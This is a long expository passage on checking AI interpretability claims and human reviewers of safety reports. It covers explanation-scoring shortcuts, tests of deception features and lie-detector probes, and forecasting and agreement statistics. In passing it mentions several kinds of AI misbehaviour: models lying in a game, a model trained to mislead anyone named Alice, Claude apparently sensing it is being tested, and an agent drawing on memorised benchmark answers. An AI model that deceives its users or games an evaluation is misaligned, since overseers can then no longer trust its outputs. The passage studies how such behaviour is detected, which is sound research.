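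A general warning may not help much. In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues told the AI models to check for contradictions, but the models did not identify them at a higher rate. Naming the figure, without saying anything was wrong with it, raised the rate from 4.3% to 20.4%. People may respond differently, but an organisation that announces swap tests would be wise to keep changing which part of the report it alters.

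## Reviewing explanations of what happens inside a model

A language model has far more features than people could describe or check, so interpretability researchers already test explanations in bulk, with one AI system writing each description and another scoring it. A person asked to approve "this feature detects deception" may see only the description, a few passages and the score, so the value of the approval depends on what the scoring can detect.

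### How an AI system describes a feature

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few directions chosen from a large set. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that its training rewards accurate rebuilding but not readability, so the directions come without names. To name one, researchers usually show a language model the passages on which the direction was most active and ask it to suggest what they have in common. For the invented deception feature, most of the passages involved somebody lying.

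A second model then scores the description by using it to predict the feature's activity. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the scorer can work in several ways:

- In *simulation*, it reads the description and a passage, and predicts how active the feature is on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.
- In *detection*, it judges whether a passage contains anything that fits the description.
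- In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passage carry marks, and it judges whether those tokens fit the description.

Detection and fuzzing mix passages on which the feature was active with passages on which it wasn't. The score is often

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active passages accepted + share of inactive passages rejected)

A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.5.

OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023, with GPT-4 as the scorer. EleutherAI, a research group, later made scoring about 150 times cheaper by using detection and open models, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). At that price, researchers can score descriptions of millions of features, most of which nobody will read.

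### Plausible and faithful explanations

Šekrst and Geld use a distinction from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately describes how the model reaches its output. For example, "the model deciding to soften bad news" could be wrong even though it is a plausible account of some internal state.

A reader can judge from the text whether an explanation is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model. Suppose two features are most active on the same twenty passages about con artists. Outside those passages, one feature is active whenever the model misleads a user, and the other is never active. A reader given only the twenty passages and the description "detects deception" will reach the same verdict for both features, although the description is right for only one. Reading more slowly wouldn't help, because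 the passages don't show how the features behave elsewhere.

A reviewer can still catch some bad explanations by reading them, such as a "deception" label on passages that are all recipes. But an odd explanation isn't necessarily wrong, since a network may not compute in ways that people find natural.

Scoring a description is a stronger check than reading it because scoring compares the description with the feature's actual activity. But simulation, detection and fuzzing test only which text activates a feature, not what the rest of the network does with it. Šekrst and Geld note that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that a label can score well because it fits something that merely correlates with the feature's role.

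### Descriptions that are too broad

A score can also fail on the half it covers. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 passages involve deception, 20 of those 100 are about con artists, and the feature is active on exactly those 20. "Overlap" below is the number of passages that both fit the description and activate the feature, divided by the number that do either.

| Description | Active passages that fit it | Fitting passages that are active | Overlap |
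|---|---|---|---|
| "Con artists" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 |
| "Deception" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 100 | 0.20 |
| "Con artists selling fake art" | 5 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0.25 |

A reviewer who looks only at the feature's top passages is checking how many passages where the feature is active fit the explanation, and "deception" does as well on that measure as the correct explanation.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose two sanity checks for methods that score explanations. They started with correct labels for a part of a network, recording which inputs contain the concept. Then they either deleted half of the positive labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, or added as many false ones, which makes it too broad. A usable method should give a lower score in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods they tested passed, including overlap and ordinary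 correlation. They consider passing necessary but not sufficient for a method to be usable.

Correlation failed when the researchers calculated it on a common kind of sample, in which half the passages are the feature's most active ones and the rest are random. Adding false labels lowered the score for 99.9% of the real units they tested with ordinary sampling, but for only 60% with the top-and-random sample. The con-artist example suggests why. Only 0.8% of the passages involve deception without con artists, so 25 random passages have an 82% chance of including none. Without any such passages, the sample can't be used to distinguish "deception" from "con artists".

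Explanation methods need tests of their own. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. Some methods gave the same output after the researchers randomised the network's weights, so those outputs could not have explained what the network had learned. Later work found that automated scores also give good ratings to features from language models with random weights.

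### Scoring without reading the explanation

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Xupeng Chen found a different fault, in the examples that scorers receive. Chen examined 1,001 past fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research. The runs covered 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model.

A typical run has 20 active examples and five inactive ones. The software cuts each active example to 17 tokens around the point where the feature was strongest, so in 91.3% of them the peak falls on the ninth token, in the centre. It then marks the tokens on which the feature was strongly active, which nearly always include the centre. Inactive examples have no such tokens, and the software instead marks positions that almost never include the centre.

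One can therefore get nearly every example right by answering yes whenever the centre token carries a mark. Chen compared this rule with the AI scorers, and later tested a commercial model called Jev on examples without the cue:

| Test | How the answers were produced | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, stored examples (chance is 0.5) | AI scorers | 0.838 |
| | Yes if the centre token carries a mark | 0.979 |
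| | Number of marks alone | 0.969 |
| Simulation, clean windows (chance is 0) | Jev with the real explanation | 0.331 |
| | Jev with a shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| | Best single position for all features | 0.015 |

The clean windows are stretches of ordinary web text that Chen cut at random points, so the peak could fall anywhere. The two halves of the table use different kinds of score, so 0.331 is not a worse result than 0.838, and it is much more informative about whether the scorer used the explanation.

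The centre rule's score is less certain than it looks, because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked and Chen had to rebuild the marks from the site's code. If the marks on inactive examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the AI scorers would no longer be statistically significant. The rule based on the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions.

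Chen proposes treating a score as evidence about an explanation only if it exceeds the best score that any rule can get on the same examples while ignoring the explanation, and if shuffling the explanations brings it down to that level or lower. Nobody can try every possible rule, so the researcher lists a family of them in advance. Shuffling is a swap test for the scorer. Jev passed on the clean windows. An open model with eight billion parameters also scored far better with real explanations than with shuffled ones, 0.194 against 0.019. But Chen could not distinguish the open model's results from those of a rule that picked the best position for each feature after seeing the answers, which is a hard rule to beat.

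This does not establish that the AI scorers on Neuronpedia took the shortcut. To test that, Chen needed examples in which relying on the centre mark would give the wrong answer, and a subset of the runs contained only 16 for each of three scorers. In 11 of these, the feature was active but the centre was unmarked, and each scorer accepted nine or ten. The scorers rejected all five examples with an inactive feature and a marked centre. So they rarely followed the cue, but 16 examples are too few to be conclusive, and Chen could not rule out that they used the number of marks. A separate test did not show that the position cue changed which features ranked highest.

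The AI scorers may well have read every explanation, but their score of 0.838 is not evidence that they did, because a scorer that read none could have scored higher. The test therefore could not detect nominal scoring, whether or not any occurred. A swap test on people has the same weakness if they can identify the altered reports from something other than the evidence.

There is a mathematical way to remove such a cue. Let *D* be the largest difference between the probability that an active example's marks form one of some set of patterns and the same probability for an inactive example. Then no rule that depends only on the marks can have a balanced accuracy above

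½ × (1 + *D*)

If the centre is marked in 98% of active examples and 2% of inactive ones, *D* is at least 0.96, and a rule based on the marks can score 0.98. If every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups, *D* is 0 and every such rule scores 0.5. Chen derived this design but did not build it.

### Comparing an agent with experts

Another way to check explanations is to compare them with ones experts have published. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The agent ran its own experiments on six groups of network components whose roles researchers had already described. Most were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. A judge model, GPT-5, compared the agent's explanations with the published ones, and the agent seemed to do fairly well.

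Some of the published explanations proved unreliable. Researchers had labelled one component a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head more accurately would have lost marks.

Claude had also memorised at least one answer. The researchers asked it about a well-known circuit that helps GPT-2 small finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They didn't let Claude run an experiment, but it still listed the circuit's components and their roles. The memorisation would have been easy to miss because, during the analysis, Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

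Haklay and colleagues then tested how much the agent's explanations depended on its experiments by mixing the real results with randomly rearranged ones. Accuracy barely changed until the rearranged results made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, so memory can't explain all of the agent's accuracy. Below 70%, Claude might have been relying on memory, or it might have detected the real pattern despite the noise.

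They also suggest a check that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Experts' groupings of heads did better on this measure than random groupings in all five tasks where the researchers tried it, and the agent's groupings usually fell in between. The check can show that two heads belong together, but not that a description of their job is correct.

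### Explanations scored by reconstruction

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that seems to avoid the need for an answer key. It uses two modified copies of a language model. The *verbaliser* turns the activity at one point in the network into a few short paragraphs of English. The *reconstructor* gets only the English and tries to recover the activity. Training rewards both for a close match, and researchers report

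variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activity)

Anthropic's versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this objective doesn't require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activity.

Šekrst and Geld explain why the score can support the part of a text that identifies a state but can't refute the part about what the state does. A text might first list words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then add that the model is choosing to put bad news gently. The listed words may be all the reconstructor needs to find the state. If so, the score would stay the same if someone deleted the claim about softening bad news, or replaced it with a false claim that happens to have little effect on the reconstruction.

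Experiments on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, fit this argument. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from such explanations and replaced them one at a time with false ones. The explanations reconstructed the activity well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where chance is 0, but replacing a claim noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of the claims. Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the test can miss claims that matter.

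Training a natural language autoencoder normally starts from an AI system's guesses about what the model is thinking. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* used deliberately false guesses instead. The finished system explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, even though an AI judge rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the reconstructor relies heavily on that part. Only 7.6% of the normal system's claims were plausible by the end of training, though Anthropic's larger version did considerably better, especially on general themes.

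The verbaliser can still be useful for suggesting hypotheses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading its output for recurring themes and checking them by other means, as they did in their case studies. In one, the text suggested that Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to refer to "mouse" and related words instead, reconstructed the activity from both versions, and added the difference to Claude's real activity. Claude then switched its rhyme about half the time. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to the training signal that limits the growth of invented details.

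Šekrst and Geld reply that the other means are unavailable for the uses people most want the tool for, such as finding hidden aims. For example, Anthropic used it to look for signs that Claude suspected it was in a test. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so the researchers made the test inputs more realistic, and the signs became less frequent, as expected. But the signs would also have become less frequent if they reflected a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts. Šekrst and Geld recommend listing claims about a state's purpose separately, as hypotheses, until an intervention has tested them.

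### A review of the deception feature that could fail

A reviewer can apply all this to "this feature detects deception" by asking for evidence that could prove the description wrong.

The first step is to write down rival descriptions. Two obvious ones are text about deception and the word "lie". A less obvious one is disobedience. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect lying from a model's internal activity. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The probes had to distinguish a true answer in the wrong format, "(13)", from a false answer in the right format, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, which suggests that they had learned to detect disobedience more than falsehood. The remaining one failed a different test.

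The reviewer then needs texts on which the descriptions disagree:

| Test text | Deception by the model | Text about deception | The word "lie" | Breaking an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model obeys an instruction to give a customer a false refund deadline | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Model accurately summarises a novel about a forger | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
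| Model explains the phrase "the lie of the land" | Inactive | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Model gives a correct sum in the wrong format | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Somebody who hasn't seen the feature's activity should write these texts, perhaps 50 of each kind. The reviewer should decide beforehand what would count as failure, such as activity on fewer than 40 of the refund texts or on more than five of any other kind. If the feature is active on 7 refund texts and 46 summaries of novels, its description in the report has to change to "responds to text about deception".

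An AI system can easily write test texts. The evaluation in *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a model write five texts that should activate a feature according to its description and five that shouldn't. But a model that gets only the word "deception" may well write about con artists, and then the wrong description passes, so the model also needs the list of rival descriptions.

Real deception labels can fail this kind of test. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, put language models in a game in which lying about their role helped them win. Features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive in most examples where the model lied. The researchers call their findings preliminary.

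So far the review has tested only when the feature is active. To test whether the network uses it as a signal of deception, the reviewer needs a prediction of what changing its activity will do. Šekrst and Geld describe a good example. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a feature that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the answer had stayed the same, that would have been evidence against their explanation.

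A prediction used to test an explanation has to match what the explanation claims. When DeLeeuw and colleagues turned down deception-related features, the model kept lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. This is evidence against the idea that those features produce lies. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they detect lies, because a model could keep lying even if it no longer detected its lies. If a feature does detect lies, a better prediction might be that turning it up during an honest exchange makes the model more likely to say yes when asked whether it has just misled the user. The reviewer should compare this effect with the effect of turning up random features by the same amount, because a strong enough push in any direction can make a model's answers strange.

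A reviewer who had already made up their mind could still approve a report that fails here, but the agreed thresholds would make that visible.

### What the review would leave open

Even the labels on the refund texts are open to dispute. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a deliberate attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model that follows an instruction to mislead a customer may only be playing a role. A model that learned in training to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing so by reflex, without trying to make them believe anything. In other cases the prompt may have changed what the model takes to be true, so its false statement is honest. If the labels are wrong, the feature could pass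 the review by detecting role-play rather than deception.

The reviewer also can't test a rival explanation that nobody has thought of. On one model, von Klinski and colleagues found that an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for misleading cues almost perfectly, but did far worse than chance when the model was playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. They concluded that there were probably other cues nobody had identified.

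A successful intervention rules out some explanations but still leaves more than one. If turning the feature up makes the model say that it misled the user, the feature might represent deception, guilt, an accusation, or a tendency to answer yes. The reviewer can rule out the last of these by adding questions unrelated to deception whose honest answer is no. Distinguishing the other three requires further tests, each with its own correctly labelled examples.

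## Whether the reviewer understands what was approved

Altering reports takes work, and some reviewers resent it. An organisation can also just ask the reviewer about the report. Take the honesty report in its original form. Somebody who examined it should be able to do four things that would be difficult for somebody who only signed it:

- restate the argument without the text: the score fell from 82 to 74 when the model had a reason to lie, but the control score stayed at 91, so the model still knows the answers
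- name the step that carries most weight, meaning the one whose failure would most damage the conclusion (here, the control test)
- say what result would have led to rejection, such as a control score that also fell
- predict experiments that nobody has run yet, such as what happens when a person regrades the answers by hand.

People can pass or fail each of these for the wrong reasons, though:

| Ability | A real reviewer who lacks it | A nominal reviewer who has it |
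|---|---|---|
| Restating the argument | Based the verdict on the control scores and forgot the rest | Memorised the summary |
| Naming the weightiest step | Would have refused over any faulty step, so never ranked them | Answers "the control test" for every report and is often right |
| Saying what would have led to rejection | Recognises a bad result on sight but can't describe one in advance | Names a sensible result but would have approved anyway |
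| Predicting experiments | Judged the evidence well, but the new experiment went wrong for unrelated reasons | Knows that most follow-ups succeed, and predicts success |

So none of the four abilities is strictly necessary for a real review. Being able to say what would have led to rejection comes closest, because a review is real only if some evidence would have changed the verdict, but a reviewer can meet that condition without being able to put the evidence into words. The four abilities are not sufficient even together, because a reviewer who has them all may have decided to approve the report before opening it.

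The answers are still useful evidence. Few careful readers would fail all four questions an hour after signing.

### Feeling sure of an explanation

Reviewers' own ratings of how well they understood a report are a poor substitute for these questions. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand how things work, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their method. Participants learned a 7-point scale with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge, and used it to rate their understanding of 48 items such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower.

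People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the same illusion in experts as well as novices. Reviewers of interpretability research may be prone to it too, since many of the claims they approve are about mechanisms.

However, a fall in someone's rating of their own understanding is not a good measure of what they failed to understand. In *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people also lowered their ratings for things they had not explained, such as speedometers after explaining helicopters or zippers. An organisation should therefore assess the explanation itself and ignore the change in confidence.

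Technical language makes poor explanations harder to recognise. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some read circular explanations, such as "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light". Others read a version that mentioned colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves but explained little more. The added jargon raised satisfaction by 0.68 points on average. Made-up jargon also raised satisfaction, apparently because readers assumed the terms filled the gap in the explanation.

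When 512 people had to write their own explanations, the advantage of jargon shrank by 0.55 points but did not disappear. Other people then rated a selection of these explanations. Those that repeated jargon from the original scored 0.92 points higher than those written after reading an original without jargon. A manager who grades a reviewer's restatement without knowing the subject could easily make the same mistake, so it is better to ask for the argument in ordinary words and then ask a question that the report doesn't answer. The participants were laypeople, and specialists should be harder to fool with terms from their own field.

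Chatbot explanations may increase overconfidence. *Overconfidence without Understanding* describes an experiment with 102 students, who predicted how well they could answer four questions and then wrote their answers. One group first got explanations from a customised ChatGPT, another first read the same texts, and a third did neither. The chatbot group's predictions exceeded its later self-ratings by the most, and its answers were less accurate than the reading group's. The groups were small, but the result is relevant to a reviewer who questions an AI agent instead of reading its report.

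A reviewer who can restate an agent's account perfectly may still not know how the agent reached its conclusion. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points to evidence that the reasoning a language model writes out does not faithfully represent its computations.

### Naming the grounds for rejection in advance

A reviewer who has already approved a report can easily invent a result that would have changed the verdict, so it is better to ask for one after the reviewer has read the methods but before they see the results. Researchers do something similar when they preregister a study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration as a way to expose such illusions.

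For the honesty report, a reviewer might write, "I will reject this if the control score falls by more than three points." If the score falls by eight points and she approves the report anyway, she needs to explain why. She may have a good reason, but if she makes exceptions in nine reports out of ten, her conditions aren't affecting her verdicts.

A condition for rejection can also be too weak to matter. "I would reject it if the data were fabricated" is true of nearly everyone and rules out almost no results. To check for this, a colleague can list ten results the experiment could plausibly have produced and count how many would meet the condition.

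A reviewer who keeps to a condition shows that the verdict depends on the evidence, but not that the condition is a good one. The reviewer who approves only reports of drops larger than six points could write that rule down in advance, follow it every time, and still approve reports in which the grading program misread the answers.

### Scoring predictions

It may take years to find out whether the model became less honest, but researchers can often run a follow-up experiment within days. If the reviewer states a probability for each possible result beforehand, researchers can check those predictions against what happens. This can't settle the conclusion, but it can show whether the reviewer understood the original experiment well enough to predict the result of the next one. With finished research, the reviewer might already have heard the result, but a new experiment doesn't have one yet.

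The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Here *N* is the number of predictions, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a reviewer makes four predictions about the honesty report:

| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error | Squared error for "50%" |
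|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score is still below 78 after regrading by hand | 0.9 | Yes | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| A different honesty test also shows a fall | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Repeating the training produces a fall of at least five points | 0.8 | No | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| The fall is confined to one type of question | 0.2 | No | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.195** | **0.25** |

The reviewer scores better than somebody who always says 50%, despite one confident mistake. Exaggerating doesn't help, because reviewers get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

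But 0.25 is an easy score to beat when most follow-ups succeed. If 80% of them do, a person who always says 80% will average 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16 without reading anything. Center for Open Science's *Predicting replicability challenge round 3 results* separates three parts of the score, which combine as follows:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is highest when they happen half the time. Calibration error is low if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. If 80% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 80% has perfect calibration but no resolution, so resolution is the part that matters for detecting nominal review.

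Even resolution can come from general knowledge, since a reviewer may know that regrading rarely changes a score and that repeated training often does. The organisation should therefore ask the same question about many reports and compare the reviewer's answers with those of a colleague who has seen only the summaries.

This takes a lot of predictions. Suppose a well-calibrated reviewer always says either 70% or 30%, and so can expect a score of 0.21. The organisation would need roughly 165 predictions for an 80% chance of showing that this reviewer beats 0.25. It would need about 18 for an equally well-calibrated reviewer who always says 90% or 10%. Both figures assume that the outcomes are independent, which they won't be if several come from the same report.

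A reviewer's predictions can be checked against the conclusion they approved before anybody runs the experiments. If a reviewer has approved the conclusion that the model became less honest, but gives only a 30% chance that a different honesty test will show a decline in honesty, the reviewer should explain how that prediction is consistent with the approval.

### How well researchers predict replications

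The best evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from replications, in which researchers repeat a published study with new data. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, combined four projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, 49% of which replicated. Researchers first gave forecasts in a survey, then traded contracts that paid out if a finding replicated, so the final price served as a group forecast. These prediction markets were right 73% of the time, and the survey averages were right 66% of the time.

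Forecasters were too optimistic, predicting under both methods that over 60% of the findings would replicate. They were better at recognising weak findings. In the markets, they expected 31 findings to fail, and only three of those replicated. About a third of the findings they expected to replicate did not.

Predicting replication from the *p*-value alone would have been about as accurate as using the markets. The *p*-value of a result is the probability of getting data at least as extreme if there were no real effect. Findings with *p*-values of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the others 28%. Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would therefore also have been right about 73% of the time. Market prices correlated somewhat better with the outcomes, at 0.58 against 0.46, but a reviewer could match the markets' accuracy while ignoring nearly everything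 in the paper.

Forecasters in larger and newer projects showed similar or weaker skill. SCORE, a programme involving 865 researchers, attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers and succeeded with 49%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares two sets of forecasts for 3,000 papers, though the researchers could check them against only 37 replications. Prediction markets had a median accuracy of 73%, and groups that discussed each paper had 68%. Given one finding that replicated and one that didn't, either method would rank them correctly about 76% of the time. The discussion method scored 94% on that measure in an earlier validation study (*Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*).

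*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found only suggestive evidence that forecasts correlated with the results. Markets predicted that 70% of 28 classic experiments would replicate, and 57% did.

Experts can also do worse than guessing. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer experts about replications of mouse experiments. On average, the experts gave replications a 75% chance of finding a statistically significant effect, but none of the five completed replications did. Their mean Brier score was 0.55 for these forecasts and 0.40 when the researchers included forecasts of effect size. More confident experts did worse. Five studies is a tiny sample, and because all of them failed, anyone who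 always predicted failure would have scored a perfect 0. The experts may also have judged the original papers well but underestimated how hard the experiments were to repeat.

Resolution varied widely in the Center for Open Science's competition for automated forecasts. In the first round, the top-rated claims were only four percentage points more likely to replicate than the bottom-rated ones, and no team beat 0.25. In the second round, 78% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom-rated ones, and every team beat 0.25. In the third round, only eight of 15 teams did.

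A poor prediction score is therefore weak evidence of nominal review, since attentive specialists often get one. Individual reviewers may do worse than these group results suggest, because forecasts that beat chance have mostly come from pooling experts' ratings (Fanelli, Tan and colleagues, *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions*). The outcomes are noisy too, and one original study and one replication often can't establish whether a finding replicated (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026, *Evaluation of replication success*). An organisation that scores reviewers on follow-ups should run each experiment enough times to get a clear answer.

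Good scores can also mislead. In *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents used evidence frozen at an earlier date to predict things such as which papers would win awards or attract the most citations. An AI judge that read the agents' logs noted luck or guessing in 43% of the correct runs.

### Predicting a bad measurement

Bowkis and colleagues consider training an AI agent to predict the results of honesty evaluations, in the hope that it will learn to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. They object that such training is "no better than your alignment evaluations". If the evaluations don't measure honesty, an agent can predict their results perfectly and learn little about honesty.

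A reviewer can predict a result accurately without understanding what it means. Suppose a certain kind of training always changes the format of a model's answers, and the grading program always misclassifies the new format as lying. A reviewer who has seen twenty such reports will correctly predict that the honesty score will fall again. She will earn an excellent Brier score while wrongly concluding each time that the model has become less honest.

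A follow-up that uses a different measure, such as regrading by hand, would expose this mistake. But hand grading can't show whether a model that lies in the test also lies elsewhere, and a further test of that would have its own weaknesses. For a conclusion such as "this training method makes scheming unlikely", every follow-up that researchers can safely run is another proxy. Correct predictions can therefore show that a reviewer understands how the experiments behave even when the experiments measure the wrong thing.

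### Coached answers and the cost of asking

A reviewer can also paste the report into a language model and ask it for a restatement, the most important step, a condition for rejection and a set of probabilities. The written answers then reveal little about the reviewer, and the Brier score measures the accuracy of the model's probabilities.

Questioning reviewers in person makes it harder for them to rely on a model's answers, especially if the questioner changes a detail and asks what would follow: "Suppose the control score had fallen, but only on history questions. Would you still approve?" A reviewer who has studied a model's answers closely enough to handle such questions has probably learned something about the report, although perhaps only after signing it. But each conversation might take twenty minutes, and the questioner has to know the report too, so doing this for every approval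 would use up much of the time available for reviewing.

Sampling keeps the time required manageable. Suppose a reviewer approves 200 reports a year, and the organisation picks ten at random and questions her about each one, without warning, soon after she signs it. The questioning takes a little over three hours a year, plus the questioner's preparation. If 30% of her reviews are nominal, there is about a 97% chance that the sample includes at least one. If coaching lets her pass half of the conversations about nominal reviews, the chance of catching at least one is still about 80%.

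One poor answer shouldn't count for much, because a reviewer who really reviews every report but answers poorly 5% of the time has a 40% chance of giving at least one poor answer in ten. A poor answer is a reason to question her about more reports.

Sampling works less well when nominal reviews are rare. If only 5% of her reviews are nominal, ten conversations have about a 40% chance of including one, even before any coaching. Sampling also reveals nothing specific about the other 190 reports. If a developer's decision to release a model depends on one approval, somebody should question the reviewer about that approval, whether or not it is in the sample.

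## Comparing reviewers when there is no answer key

If two or more people review the same reports, an organisation can learn something from their verdicts alone, without altering a report or questioning anybody.

How often two reviewers agree is a misleading measure of how well they review, because agreement can be higher between reviewers who don't distinguish sound conclusions from unsound ones than between reviewers who do. Two reviewers who approve everything agree every time, and two who each approve a random 95% of reports agree 90.5% of the time. If 80% of the conclusions were sound, Reviewer A, who approves 95% of sound conclusions and 30% of unsound ones, would agree with an equally good colleague only 84% of the time.

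Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two people with given approval rates would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. Reviewer A and the colleague each approve 82% of reports, so they would agree on 70.5% by chance, and κ is (0.84 − 0.705)/(1 − 0.705), or about 0.46. κ is 0 for the random pair. For the pair who approve everything, the formula divides zero by zero, which is reasonable because their verdicts don't show how they reached them.

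Kappa also depends on the share of conclusions that are sound. If 95% were sound, reviewer A and the colleague would get a κ of only 0.27, although neither had become worse at reviewing. An organisation can't fairly compare two teams' kappas unless the teams review similar reports.

### How much careful reviewers disagree

In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS measured how far the conference's decisions depended on who happened to review a paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they picked 10% of submissions at random, made a copy of each, and sent the two copies to separate committees. The committees did not know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when authors saw their first reviews, the authors later withdrew 118. The committees decided the other 764 as follows:

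| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 462 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23% of the 882. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement, so κ is about 0.35. These figures count the withdrawn papers as agreements, which is generous. *The Review Lottery* (2026) leaves them out and gets 26.6% disagreement, which lowers κ to about 0.31. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

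These were real reviews. Nearly every paper had at least three, authors could reply, and an area chair led a discussion before recommending a decision. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. Some of the other disagreements were close calls, and the disagreement rate falls to 16% if borderline recommendations count as matching the decision they nearly became.

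The committees were also judging how interesting the papers were, not only whether they were sound, and reasonable people differ about what is interesting. The committees differed most about the very best papers. One chose 29 for special presentation and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers who only had to decide whether the evidence supports a conclusion might agree more often.

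Conscientious reviewers can have a κ of only about a third, so a low κ is poor evidence that anyone is signing without reading. Estimates of κ are also imprecise. With 60 shared reports, the 95% interval around a κ of 0.35 would be roughly 0.05 to 0.65.

### Estimating error rates from the votes

Kappa measures agreement between two reviewers, but the organisation wants to know how accurate each reviewer is. With three or more reviewers, the organisation can sometimes work this out even though nobody knows which reports were sound.

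In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed guessing the correct answers, using them to estimate each person's error rates, using those rates to improve the guesses, and repeating until the results stopped changing. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that doctors can estimate the error rates of two medical tests without knowing who is ill if they apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. Dawid and Skene's procedure can settle on a poor answer if it starts from a bad guess. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) estimates accuracy more directly, from the covariances between people's votes.

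Count an approval as +1 and a rejection as −1. The covariance of two reviewers' votes is

(share of reports they agree on − share they disagree on) − (product of their average votes)

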